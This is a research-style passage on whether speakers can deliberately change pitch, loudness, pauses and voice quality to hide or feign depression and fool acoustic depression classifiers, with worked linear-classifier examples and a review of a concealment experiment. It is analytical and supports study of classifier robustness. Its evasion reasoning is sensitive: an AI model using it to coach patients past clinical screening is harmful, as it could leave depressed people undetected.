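Speakers also adjust their pitch without deciding to. In *Voice F0 Responses to Pitch-Shifted Auditory Feedback* (1997), Burnett and colleagues altered the pitch of people's voices, played the result back to them over earphones and measured how their actual voices responded. According to the follow-up, *Voice F0 Responses to Manipulations in Pitch Feedback* (1998), such studies have found that people who hear their own pitch shift up or down change the pitch they produce, usually in the opposite direction, as if correcting a mistake.

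People who hear the pitch of their own voice shifted correct for it even when told to ignore the shift. In *Auditory-motor adaptation to frequency-altered auditory feedback occurs when participants ignore feedback*, singers and non-singers heard their voices lowered by up to 100 cents (one semitone), either all at once or in steps of 2 cents. Both groups raised their actual pitch in response, as much when told to ignore the change as when told to compensate for it. Musical training therefore didn't let the singers suppress the response.

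Sharper pitch hearing doesn't seem to make the response stronger either. *Adaptation to pitch-altered feedback is independent of one's own voice pitch sensitivity* found no link between how small a pitch difference people could hear in their own voices and how much they adapted. The adaptation also faded very quickly once the pitch shift stopped.

People can still choose their pitch, as the vowel experiment shows. The automatic response may even help them hold the pitch they choose. It would interfere only if something altered the sound of their voice before it reached their ears, which rarely happens on an ordinary phone call.

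### Pitch variation

None of these experiments asked people to make their speech more or less melodic. Someone who can shift the pitch of a vowel by two to four semitones can presumably also vary their pitch more or less across a sentence, but it is unclear how consistently they could do so over a long answer.

Speakers who raise their pitch can also change their measured pitch variation unintentionally, depending on the unit the software uses. Suppose a man averages 120 Hz with a standard deviation of 20 Hz and then raises every pitch by 25%. His average becomes 150 Hz and his standard deviation 25 Hz, although the melody is the same. In semitones, the standard deviation doesn't change, because the ratios between his pitches are the same. A classifier that uses hertz would therefore detect more variation as well as higher pitch, while one that uses semitones would detect only the higher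 pitch.

Trying to speak clearly can also affect the melody, because people slow down and their pitch rises and covers a wider range. Plug, Zheng and Smith (2025) discuss this pattern in *The impact of clear speech modifications on perceived tempo*. If a depressed patient articulated carefully to sound healthy, the slower speech would make them seem more depressed to many classifiers. The higher pitch would make them seem less depressed, and the wider range could push the score either way, since researchers disagree about how pitch variation relates to depression.

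### Loudness

To speak more loudly, people breathe out harder, which raises the air pressure below the vocal folds. The higher pressure also raises F0, so louder speech is usually higher in pitch. Depressed speech is most often described as quiet and low. Speaking louder would therefore move both loudness and pitch away from that pattern, and a healthy person who spoke softly would tend to move both towards it.

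Loudness is easy to change but hard to keep steady, because people automatically raise their voices in noise, a response called the Lombard effect. According to *Neural dynamics and acoustic adaptations during the Lombard effect*, it typically begins when background noise passes 43 decibels. Above 55 decibels, the voice gets about 0.38 decibels louder for each extra decibel of noise. F0 also rises, the length of vowels and syllables changes, and more of the voice's energy falls around the second and third formants.

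If the noise around a caller rose from 55 to 71 decibels, their voice would become about 6 decibels louder, roughly the increase produced by halving their distance to the microphone. A depressed person calling from a busy street might sound louder and higher-pitched than usual without trying to deceive anyone.

*Inhibiting the Lombard effect* (Pick, Siegel and colleagues, 1989) tested in three experiments whether people could avoid raising their voices in noise. Instructions alone made little difference. But when a display showed speakers how loud they were, they learned to suppress the increase, and they continued to do so after the display was gone. They seem to have done this by speaking more quietly overall, not by reacting less to the noise. *The vanished Lombard effect* (Weiss, 1993) interprets the work as showing that training can reduce the effect but not eliminate it.

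Therrien, Lyons and Balasubramaniam (2012), in *Sensory Attenuation of Self-Produced Feedback*, got a similar result under tighter control. Eight students repeated the syllable "ba" once a second and tried to match a target of 80 decibels while a line on a screen showed their actual level. After ten seconds, the software replaced the sound of their voices in their headphones with loud noise, removed the line, did both or changed nothing. The students got louder whenever they couldn't hear themselves, though less so if they could still see the line. Their loudness had an average standard deviation of about 1.2 decibels, so they were fairly consistent on this very simple task.

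Therrien and colleagues suggest that the brain predicts the sensations caused by a person's own actions and partly cancels them. Speaking would then feel weaker than it is, and people who can't hear themselves would compensate by speaking more forcefully. The experiment fits this explanation but didn't test it directly. They also describe a 1994 study in which experienced choral singers learned to resist the Lombard effect by following instructions, so training may help with loudness, unlike with the pitch corrections.

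In the experiments with displays, feedback helped people control a feature of their voice that they couldn't control by intention alone. Classifier scores might similarly help an informed speaker who practises with them. But a loudness display shows one feature continuously, whereas a depression score arrives after the recording and doesn't show which feature to change, so practising with a score is likely to be slower and less reliable.

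### Speaking rate and pauses

Quené (2007), in *On the just noticeable difference for tempo in speech*, played listeners speech samples from several speakers at different tempos and estimated that the smallest change they could notice was about 5%, or 0.2 syllables per second at a rate of 4 syllables per second. Halving the pauses in the earlier 150-syllable example raised the speaking rate by 14%, which most listeners would notice.

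Speakers often vary their tempo by more than 5% without meaning to. Quené (2005), in *Modeling of between-speaker and within-speaker variation in spontaneous speech tempo*, analysed a large collection of Dutch interviews and found that tempo depended mainly on the length of the phrase. The speaker's sex, age and region made no clear difference. Someone trying to keep up a steady, lively pace therefore has to counteract changes caused by the length of their phrases.

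The differences linked to depression may be even smaller. In Wadle's study of hospital patients, speech rate accounted for about 1% or less of the variation in symptoms, a correlation of around 0.1. So when a patient's symptoms were one standard deviation worse, their speech was only about a tenth of a standard deviation slower. If that patient's speech rate normally varied by 10%, the slowing would be about 1%, far too little to hear. A deliberate, audible change would be several times larger. Patients with severe slowing may differ from this average.

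Speaking rate and pauses are probably among the easiest features to change, because people understand what "talk faster" and "pause less" mean. But this is an inference from everyday experience, since neither of Quené's papers tested whether speakers could change them when asked. Talking faster may also make vowels less distinct, which a classifier could treat as a sign of poor articulation.

### Lying and mental load

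Pauses are harder to control when a speaker has to make something up. In *Speech timing cues reveal deceptive speech in social deduction board games* (2022), Zhang, McGettigan and Belyk recorded 14 adults over 13 online rounds of Secret Hitler. The game secretly splits players into a larger team, which usually benefits from telling the truth, and a smaller team, which has to lie about who its members are. It reveals everyone's role at the end, so the researchers could check which statements had been false. They compared 116 lies with 350 true statements on the same subjects (for example, "I'm a Liberal").

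Lies were about twice as likely as true statements to contain a silent pause, and the pauses were 76% longer. Lies were also nearly three times as likely to contain a filled pause such as "um", but only 5.9% of true statements had one, which implies that only about one lie in six did.

Average pitch was 2.4 Hz lower in lies, a difference that chance could easily produce, and pitch variation didn't change measurably. But the confidence interval for average pitch ran from about 10 Hz lower to 6 Hz higher. A 10 Hz drop would be almost as large as the 12 Hz gap in Scherer's study, so the experiment can't rule out a change that would matter to a classifier.

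Researchers have two main explanations for changes in a liar's voice. The cognitive load explanation is that a liar has to invent something plausible and check it against what the listener already knows, and pausing gives them time to do so. The arousal explanation is that lying makes people anxious, which tightens the muscles of the larynx and raises their pitch. The board-game results support the first explanation but don't refute the second, because a game among hobbyists may not cause much anxiety. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that liars may control their pitch well enough to hide the effect of arousal.

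The timing result needs some caution. One player told 32 of the 116 lies. The statistical models accounted for differences in how much each player usually paused, but not for differences in how much lying changed each player's pausing. The main models also didn't adjust for the length or type of statement, so if players lied more often in long explanations than in short claims, the extra length could account for some of the extra pauses. Earlier studies of deception found inconsistent and generally modest effects on both pauses and pitch.

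If the result holds, people who try to hide depression in free speech could make their measured speech look more depressed. Someone who answers "How was your day?" by inventing a pleasant day has to make up the story and monitor their voice at the same time. The extra pauses would resemble one of the more consistent signs of depression. Pauses from making up symptoms would instead help a healthy person feign depression.

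The load should be lower if the person tells the truth about an ordinary event in a brighter voice, or reads a set text aloud, because neither requires inventing a story. The speaker still has to pay attention to how they sound. The study doesn't show how much load this would add, because the board-game players weren't asked to control their voices.

### Resonance

Speakers can lengthen the vocal tract by lowering the larynx or pushing the lips forward, which lowers the formants and brings them closer together. Pisanski and colleagues estimated the tract's length as c ÷ 2ΔF, where c is the speed of sound and ΔF is the average spacing between the first four formants.

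When trying to sound large, men lengthened their estimated vocal tracts by an average of 0.92 cm (5.3%) and women by 0.54 cm (3.6%). For the average man, that would reduce the spacing between formants from about 1,007 to 957 Hz. When people tried to sound small, the changes were smaller, at 3.0% for men and 1.4% for women. Listeners can detect formant changes of about 5%, so only the men's lengthening was large enough, on average, for others to notice.

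A few people could do much more, and one man increased his estimated vocal tract length by 4 cm. *Individual differences in vocal size exaggeration* (Belyk, Waters and colleagues, 2022) used real-time magnetic resonance imaging to observe the vocal tract directly while people tried to sound larger or smaller. Their ability varied greatly, and some could barely do it, so an average result is a poor guide to what a particular speaker could achieve. Speakers who disguise their identity use some of the same adjustments.

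The proposed effects of depression are on the second formant, the distinctness of vowels, and the coordination of the tongue, jaw and lips, not simply on the length of the vocal tract. Someone who can imitate a large person may therefore be no better than anyone else at changing these features. Careful articulation may change them more, because it should help the tongue reach its targets.

Speakers change their MFCCs whenever they talk, but they have no obvious way to raise the second coefficient without changing the fourth, and they couldn't hear whether they had succeeded. The same is true of embeddings.

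### Voice quality

People have some control over voice quality, since they can whisper or make their voices breathy or creaky. A healthy person could use a breathy voice to lower their harmonics-to-noise ratio, and researchers often associate a lower ratio with depression.

Making the vocal folds vibrate more regularly than usual is probably harder. In the earlier example, jitter of 1.1% came from differences of about 0.06 milliseconds between neighbouring cycles. The folds vibrate about 200 times a second, so nobody can time each cycle. A speaker could affect jitter only indirectly, such as by changing their loudness or throat tension, and would have little idea of the result.

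Researchers have studied control of voice quality much less than control of pitch or loudness. Schenck, Hilger and colleagues (2020) note in *The Effect of Pitch and Loudness Auditory Feedback Perturbations on Vocal Quality* that there is little information about the role of auditory feedback in voice quality. *Modifications of auditory feedback and its effects on the voice*, a review, includes four studies of people who heard their own voices amplified. Both voice quality and control of F0 improved. The speakers weren't trying to produce a particular quality, so the studies show that hearing oneself affects voice quality, but they don't show how much people can change it on purpose.

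### Noticing one's own emotional tone

Someone who tries to sound cheerful usually aims for an overall impression, not a certain pitch or pause length, and also needs to notice when that impression slips. In *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states*, Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people notice such changes. While participants talked, they heard their own voices through software that secretly made them sound happier, sadder or more afraid. Other listeners accepted the altered voices as natural examples of the emotions, but the great majority of the speakers didn't realise that anything had changed.

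*DAVID*, a paper about a program that alters a voice's emotional tone in real time, notes that the participants didn't compensate for the changes when they spoke. In the pitch-shift experiments, by contrast, people compensated even when told not to. Aucouturier and colleagues conclude that speakers don't continuously check their voices against an emotional target.

That conclusion may not apply to someone who is trying to deceive. The participants had no reason to sound happy or sad, whereas a person hiding their mood has a particular way they want to sound and a motive to listen closely to their own voice. Still, the result suggests that people can be poor judges of how emotional they sound, and that a speaker could believe they sounded healthy when they didn't.

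The participants' feelings also moved towards the emotion they heard in their own voices, according to their own reports and their skin conductance. If deliberate acting has the same effect, a person who put on a cheerful voice might become slightly more cheerful, and part of the change in an emotion classifier's output would reflect a real change in how they felt. This remains a guess because the experiment used software, not acting.

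### How long control lasts

The clearest measurements of deliberate control come from very short tasks. Pisanski's speakers said five vowels in each voice, and each of Therrien's trials lasted 20 seconds. A person who can control their voice for that long might manage a 25-second sample, but tiredness, noise and attention to the conversation would make it harder to keep up for a whole appointment. Most participants were also healthy, so the results don't show whether depressed speakers have the energy to make the same changes.

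The table lists features roughly from easiest to hardest to change deliberately. "Inferred" means the rating doesn't come from an experiment in which people changed that feature on request.

| Feature | Ease of deliberate control | What may change with it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness | Easy to change, hard to keep steady in noise | Pitch and vowel length | Steadiness measured by Pick and colleagues and Therrien and colleagues; ease of change inferred |
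| Pitch level | Easy to raise, harder to lower | Loudness, and pitch variation in hertz | Measured on single vowels by Pisanski and colleagues |
| Speaking rate | Probably easy for short periods | Pauses and distinctness of vowels | Inferred |
| Pauses | Probably easy when reading, harder when inventing an answer | Speaking rate | Inferred, partly from the lies recorded by Zhang and colleagues |
| Pitch variation | Probably easy to change roughly, hard to set exactly | Pitch level | Inferred |
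| Overall formant spacing | Small changes for most people, with large individual differences | MFCCs | Measured by Pisanski and colleagues and Belyk and colleagues |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | Probably easy to lower with a breathy voice, hard to raise | Loudness | Inferred |
| Jitter and shimmer | Probably only indirect | Loudness and pitch | Inferred |
| MFCCs and embeddings | Easy to disturb, very hard to steer | Most other features | Inferred |

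## When a change of voice changes the classifier's decision

Speakers can easily change some features of their voices but can barely change others. Whether they can change a classifier's decision depends on how much weight the classifier gives each feature and how far their score is from the threshold.

### Scores and feasible changes

The simplest type of classifier is linear. It multiplies each acoustic feature by a weight and adds up the results:

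score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x values are the features, the w values are their weights and b is a constant. Mathematicians shorten the formula to w·x + b. The classifier flags the speaker as depressed if the score exceeds a threshold.

A speaker can't set the x values directly, but can only speak differently and let the software measure the result. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the same difficulty for people who disguise malicious Android apps. They may know which numbers would fool a detector without knowing how to write an app that produces them.

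Pierazzi and colleagues list four limits on such an attacker, and each has a counterpart in speech. The speaker can make only the changes their voice allows. They still have to do the task, such as answering a clinician's question. The voice has to sound natural enough not to arouse suspicion, at least if a person is listening. The change also has to survive any processing of the recording, such as noise removal or automatic volume adjustment.

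Call the recordings that a speaker could produce within these limits F, and the threshold t. Concealment can succeed if at least one recording in F scores t or less:

minimum over F of (w·x + b) ≤ t

Feigning can succeed if the speaker can produce at least one recording that scores above the classifier's threshold. Research on "strategic classification", which studies how people respond to automated decisions about them, uses a similar idea. For example, *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) represents each person's options as the set of feature values they can reach from their current ones.

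### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and don't describe any real product. Suppose a classifier uses pause time, pitch variation and a spectral measure that speakers can't deliberately control. Each is given in standard deviations from the healthy average, so 0 is typical of a healthy speaker. Classifier A uses this formula, with a threshold of 1.0:

score = 0.8 × pause time − 0.6 × pitch variation + 0.7 × spectral measure

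A depressed speaker has long pauses (1), flat pitch (−1) and a raised spectral measure (1). Their score is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 2.1, so the classifier flags them. If they bring their pauses and pitch variation to the healthy average, only the spectral term remains. The score falls to 0.7, and the classifier no longer flags them.

Classifier B is the same except that the spectral measure has a weight of 1.2.

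| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed speaker, natural voice | 2.1 (flagged) | 2.6 (flagged) |
| Same speaker, healthy pauses and pitch variation | 0.7 (cleared) | 1.2 (flagged) |
| Average healthy speaker, natural voice | 0 (cleared) | 0 (cleared) |
| Healthy speaker imitating long pauses and flat pitch | 1.4 (flagged) | 1.4 (flagged) |

The same performance fools A but not B, because B gives more weight to something the speaker can't change. However, the extra weight doesn't prevent feigning, because a healthy speaker can still get flagged by adding 1.4 points through pauses and pitch alone.

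Classifier B also wrongly flags more honest healthy speakers than A does. If the three features were independent and normally distributed among these speakers, A would flag about 21% of them and B about 26%. Raising B's threshold would reduce these errors but also make concealment easier.

### Small changes to a recording and large changes of voice

Most research on fooling classifiers gives the attacker a different set of options. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise researchers to begin with a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, can do and knows. The usual threat model allows any change that satisfies

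D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, D measures the difference between them and ε is a small limit. For audio, the rule might be that no sample of the waveform changes by more than ε. According to *STAA-Net* (2024), a paper on attacking emotion classifiers, most audio attacks use limits of this general type. They can be very effective: every attack tried by Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024), in *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*, substantially reduced the performance of the models they built.

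An unaided speaker can change the waveform far more than ε allows, for example by talking faster, but can't adjust individual samples. A classifier's resistance to perturbations within ε therefore doesn't establish that it resists changes in how someone speaks, or vice versa.

The invented classifiers show why. For a linear classifier, the smallest total change in the features that reaches the threshold is

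(score − threshold) ÷ √(sum of the squared weights)

This is 1.1 ÷ 1.22 = 0.90 for classifier A and 1.6 ÷ 1.56 = 1.02 for classifier B. The speaker who corrects both pauses and pitch variation makes a total change of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41.

Suppose an attacker with software can make any change up to a total of 0.8. The attacker fails against both classifiers, but the speaker still fools A. Now suppose the software's limit is 1.1. The attacker defeats both classifiers, largely by altering the spectral measure in B's case, and the speaker still can't fool B. (Real attacks usually limit the change in the waveform rather than in the features, but the same reasoning applies.)

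Carlini and colleagues say that resisting small perturbations doesn't guarantee resistance to more realistic attacks, but that a classifier that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models. The second claim is reasonable if the attacker has a computer and can use the small perturbation. Classifier B shows that it doesn't follow when the attacker can only change their own voice.

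Software attacks often rely on a gradient, which measures how each tiny change in the input affects the score. *Pitch Imperfect* (2025), a paper on detecting fake speech, notes that a standard pitch-tracking algorithm doesn't allow this calculation, which makes a detector based on pitch and rhythm less vulnerable to simple attacks. But a person can raise their pitch without a gradient, so pitch may be one of the easiest features for a speaker to change, even though it is awkward for software.

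Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether protection against one type of change carries over to the other. They trained classifiers on artificially altered examples, most of which could not have occurred in reality, and then attacked them with realistic ones. The results varied by subject:

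- For one collection of traffic from networks of hijacked computers, accuracy under realistic attack rose from 0% to 100%.
- For offensive tweets, it rose from 11.6% to 19.2%, compared with 43.2% after training on realistic attacks.
- For malicious Windows programs, it went from 76.3% to 76.8% at best, compared with 95.2% after training on realistic attacks.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the directions in which the attacks moved the features, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The artificial and realistic changes scored 0.88 to 0.97 for network traffic but only 0.39 for Windows programs, where the realistic changes were also far larger. Using four times as many artificial examples didn't help with the Windows programs.

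They didn't test audio. If their explanation also holds for audio, training a depression classifier to resist tiny perturbations would protect it from a cheerful voice only if the perturbations and the cheerful voice moved the features in similar directions.

People can defeat some voice software with large, audible changes to their voices. In *Tubes Among Us* (2022), people reliably manipulated speaker identification systems by speaking through physical tubes. The altered voices came from real people speaking, which existing defences assumed wouldn't happen in an attack. The speakers used a device, though, so this isn't unaided vocal control.

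### Slips and side effects

The worked example assumed that the speaker hit both targets exactly. In practice, their pauses and pitch variation would differ between attempts. Suppose each varies independently around the healthy average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The speaker's score for classifier A would average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and would exceed 1.0 in about 27% of attempts.

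Repeated recordings could make the classifier harder or easier to fool, depending on how the clinic combines the results. If the clinic followed up anyone flagged even once in four check-ins, the speaker would have a 72% chance of being followed up. If the software averaged the four scores instead, random slips would partly cancel out and that chance would fall to about 12%. Averaging helps a speaker who succeeds more often than not. Both figures apply only if the speaker keeps up the performance in all four recordings, which may be unrealistic with software that records for weeks.

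Changing one feature can also alter others. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features. If x is the starting point and δ is the intended change, the attacker actually gets

x + δ + η

where η is the side effect. It can push the score either way, and attackers often can't calculate it in advance.

Suppose the depressed speaker corrects their pauses and pitch variation, but the effort tenses their throat and raises the spectral measure from 1 to 1.5. Classifier A's score would be 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, so it would still flag them. If the effort instead lowered the spectral measure to 0.5, the score would be only 0.35. Inventing an answer could also work against the speaker by adding pauses.

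Researchers disagree about how much protection these complications give. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes turning desired numbers into a real object as a significant barrier that usually prevents attackers from applying the usual gradient-based methods directly. But Pierazzi and colleagues got past a leading Android malware detector by inserting pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones, which took their software a few minutes per app. The software could search many combinations automatically, whereas a speaker has to record each attempt.

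### Overdoing it

If a classifier uses a linear formula, a speaker can make up for features they can't control by exaggerating the ones they can. The depressed speaker could fool even classifier B by making their pitch more varied than a typical healthy person's. With pitch variation at +0.4 instead of 0, their score would be 1.2 − 0.24 = 0.96, just below the threshold.

Some models of strategic behaviour predict this kind of exaggeration. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), each feature takes a certain amount of effort per unit of change, and people change the one that moves their score most for that effort. If raising pitch variation by one standard deviation took half as much effort as shortening pauses by one standard deviation, the speaker facing classifier A would keep their pauses the same and raise their pitch variation from −1 to about +0.83.

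Exaggeration can fail if the classifier isn't linear. Suppose, in a second invented example, that a classifier uses only pitch variation. This measure is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among healthy speakers, and a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2 among depressed speakers. Depressed speakers therefore have flatter pitch on average but also differ more from one another. Half of all speakers are depressed, and the classifier flags anyone whose probability of depression is above 50%.

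The classifier calculates the probability by comparing how common a given value is in each group. The density in the table is the height of each group's bell curve at that value.

| Pitch variation | Density, healthy | Density, depressed | Probability of depression | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.176 | 77% | Flagged |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.176 | 31% | Cleared |
| +3 | 0.004 | 0.027 | 86% | Flagged |

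The classifier flags speakers as depressed unless their pitch variation is between about −1.2 and +1.8. A depressed speaker who moves from −2 to 0 is therefore no longer flagged. If they go on to +3, the classifier rates them as even more likely to be depressed than at −2, because such varied pitch is rare among depressed people but much rarer among healthy ones.

This pattern is plausible because studies have linked depression to both flatter and more varied pitch. The classifier's decision also depends on how common depression is. If only 8.6% of speakers were depressed, the probability of depression at +3 would be 36%, and the classifier would label all three speakers in the table as not depressed.

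*Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification* (Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2019) may show overshoot in real speakers. Six untrained Finns imitated celebrities, and software scored how likely the imitator and the celebrity were to be the same person. When a celebrity's voice was already close to the imitator's own, trying to imitate it lowered the score by an average of 5.2 points (95% confidence interval ±3.9 points).

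A second program gave lower scores to imitations of very famous people, though the first program showed no clear drop for them. Vestman and colleagues suspect that people overact voices they know well, but they didn't test this explanation. Speakers trying to sound healthy may have a similar problem if they imitate an exaggerated idea of a cheerful person.

### What the speaker knows

Security researchers usually call an attacker with complete knowledge of a classifier "white-box" and one without it "black-box". Some black-box attackers can submit inputs and see the results. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds "gray-box" for attackers with partial knowledge and "no-box" for those with neither knowledge nor direct access.

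A naive speaker might shorten their pauses, which would help against classifier A, or speak more softly and calmly, which might not help. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) criticises the common assumption that people know a classifier perfectly, and notes that in practice people sometimes work to change a feature in the wrong direction.

Knowing the names of the features helps speakers concentrate on the right parts of their voice. But they can't tell from the names how much weight each feature has, or even whether to increase or decrease it. For pitch variation, the right direction may differ between classifiers.

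The best experimental evidence on whether knowing how a classifier works helps people fool it comes from phone use, not speech. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, recruited 1,557 people in Kenya to install an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a characteristic such as a high income. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the formula behind the guess. When they disclosed it, the performance of standard prediction methods fell by an average of 23%.

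Several other findings resemble the problems speakers face:

- Participants found it harder to change the standard deviation of their call lengths than the average. Pitch variation is also a measure of spread, though this doesn't prove that it is harder to change than average pitch.
- Paying people for missed outgoing calls also seemed to increase the number of texts they sent, although the estimate was uncertain (p = 0.058).
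- People differed greatly in ability. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that gaming the formula was 2.5 times easier for someone at the 90th percentile than for someone at the 10th.

The formulas used only three features, and the income formula was weak even before anyone tried to game it. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a voice classifier.

A speaker who sees their score after each attempt can learn how much each feature affects it, which they can't learn from the features' names alone. If the depressed speaker changes only their pitch variation from −1 to 0, classifier A's score falls from 2.1 to 1.5, so they learn that raising pitch variation by one standard deviation lowers the score by 0.6 points. They can measure the effect of pauses in the same way with a second test.

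Random variation makes this much slower. Suppose the speaker's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 even when they try to speak the same way. The difference between two recordings would have a standard deviation of 0.71, more than the 0.6-point effect they are trying to detect. To measure the effect with a standard error of about 0.2, they would need around 13 recordings in each style. They could test 26 recordings on a model they run at home, but probably not during clinic appointments.

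Seeing only the final result would slow speakers further. Going from 2.1 to 1.5 is progress, but classifier A would report "flagged" both times, so a speaker might give up on a change that would have worked in combination with another.

Keeping a classifier secret doesn't always improve its accuracy. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues analyse people who try to learn how a hidden classifier works, and identify conditions under which secrecy leads to more errors than openness, even if the classifier was designed to account for gaming. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that releasing some information can improve accuracy if it helps people who deserve a favourable result more than it helps those who don't. For a depression classifier, this might mean helping healthy speakers avoid false alarms without telling depressed speakers enough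 to evade detection.

A failed attack is also weaker evidence that a classifier is robust if the attacker knew little about it. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular classifier or defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen published defences they examined, although almost all had already been tested against adaptive attacks. No single method would have worked on every defence.

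Their attacks used software and complete knowledge of the models, so the result doesn't mean a determined speaker will always fool a classifier. But it is a reason to be cautious if a company reports that volunteers failed to fool its product. If the volunteers knew nothing about the classifier, the test shows how well uninformed speakers can fool it. That is useful, since many patients will be uninformed, but informed speakers might do much better.

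### Classifiers that use embeddings

A classifier based on a speech embedding, such as the 768 numbers in Kintsugi's released model, may have no feature names that would be useful for a speaker to learn.

Speakers who guess how to change their voices may have little effect on a classifier's score. Suppose a linear classifier uses 768 numbers and a change of voice moves them in a random direction. The score would typically move only 1/√768, or about one twenty-eighth, as far as it would with an equally large change in the best direction. Half of such random changes would move the score the wrong way.

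Speakers don't change their voices at random, however. An embedding may contain information about pitch, loudness and timing, and the classifier may have learned to associate some of it with depression. Sounding livelier could then lower the score even if the speaker doesn't know which numbers in the embedding changed. Large changes could also produce speech unlike anything in the training data, making the classifier's output unpredictable.

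Software has a major advantage over a speaker. If an attacker has a copy of the model, a program can often trace the score back through the network and calculate how to adjust each sample of the recording. A speaker can't follow instructions for thousands of samples per second. Seeing the score is also of limited help, because a low score doesn't suggest how to change one's voice. This is partly why Vestman and colleagues didn't show scores to their imitators.

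The speaker can still experiment. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) assumes that people approximate a complicated classifier with a straight line. They work out which way the score moves near their starting point and continue in that direction. This would work at first in the pitch example, where moving up from −2 lowers the probability of depression. But the probability is lowest at about +0.3 and then rises, so a speaker who kept going could end up flagged. To avoid this, they would need to keep checking the score as they changed their voice.

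## Experiments on hiding and feigning depression

Researchers have rarely asked people to hide or imitate depression and then measured the result. In 2015, a team at the University of Nottingham recorded depressed people trying to sound well and ran the recordings through several classifiers. An earlier team recorded healthy people pretending to be depressed, but measured only two features and didn't use a classifier. The speakers in both experiments used only their own voices.

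### How the concealment experiment worked

Solomon, Valstar and colleagues (2015), in *Objective methods for reliable detection of concealed depression*, recruited 13 women and four men, mostly postgraduate students in their twenties. The volunteers described themselves as depressed or healthy, and the team checked this with the PHQ-9 and a longer questionnaire, the Beck Depression Inventory. The team put one woman in the depressed group only because of her questionnaire answers, which made nine depressed speakers and eight healthy ones. They chose the healthy speakers to match the depressed ones as closely as possible in age, gender, cultural background and native language.

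The depressed speakers had mild to moderate symptoms, and the team excluded three people whose symptoms were more severe. A PHQ-9 score of 5, half the usual cut-off, was enough to qualify. Some of the depressed speakers may therefore have been people whom a commercial tool is designed to classify as not depressed.

An interviewer asked each person two sets of questions. After each set, the person read aloud from the third *Harry Potter* novel. The depressed speakers behaved naturally during one set and the reading that followed, and tried to hide any physical signs of depression during the other set and reading. The healthy speakers behaved naturally throughout. Only eight people tried to hide their depression, because the woman whose questionnaire answers had moved her into the depressed group didn't do the concealment task.

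The team measured pitch, loudness, MFCCs and timing. They measured timing only in the reading task, because some people had answered questions in a single sentence. The five timing measures were total time, phonation time, speaking rate, articulation rate and average syllable duration, which is the inverse of articulation rate. Everyone read the same number of syllables, so all five depend only on total time and phonation time, and a speaker who read faster would change them all.

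Solomon and colleagues trained four simple classifiers on the natural recordings only. The first was naive Bayes, which compares how common each feature value is among depressed and healthy speakers. The second was k-nearest neighbours (kNN), which gives a speaker the label of the people whose features are most similar. The other two were a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a neural network. The team tested each speaker with classifiers trained on everyone else, which prevented the speaker leakage that Yeh and colleagues measured.

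### What the classifiers got right

Naive Bayes did best when it used all the prosodic features (pitch, loudness and timing). Its accuracy fell from 88.24% on natural speech to 81.25% on concealed speech, and its sensitivity fell from 88.89% to 75%. With timing features alone, accuracy fell from 76.47% to 56.25%, not much better than chance, and sensitivity fell from 66.67% to 50%.

The table shows numbers of people, derived from the paper's accuracy and sensitivity figures, because these are easier to judge than percentages with so few speakers. The healthy speakers appear in both tests, although they never concealed anything.

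| Classifier and features | Natural test: depressed flagged (of 9) | Natural test: healthy cleared (of 8) | Concealed test: depressed flagged (of 8) | Concealed test: healthy cleared (of 8) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, timing | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 76.47% → 56.25% |
| Naive Bayes, all prosodic | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 88.24% → 81.25% |
| kNN, timing | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 76.47% → 75.00% |
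| kNN, all prosodic | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 88.24% → 75.00% |
| Random forest, timing | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 76.47% → 68.75% |
| Random forest, all prosodic | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 76.47% → 75.00% |
| Neural network, timing | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 70.59% → 62.50% |
| Neural network, all prosodic | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 76.47% → 62.50% |

Adding MFCCs to the prosodic features changed none of these results.

The best classifier missed one depressed speaker in the natural test, possibly the woman who skipped the concealment task, and two in the concealed test. Of the eight people who did both, it therefore flagged seven or eight when they spoke naturally and six when they tried to hide their depression.

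The classifiers also made more mistakes about the healthy speakers in the concealed test, presumably because the team used these speakers' recordings from the other question set. Across the four classifiers with all prosodic features, sensitivity fell from 81% (29 of 36 judgements) to 75% (24 of 32), and specificity fell from 84% (27 of 32) to 72% (23 of 32). More than half of the lost accuracy came from the healthy speakers, who weren't hiding anything.

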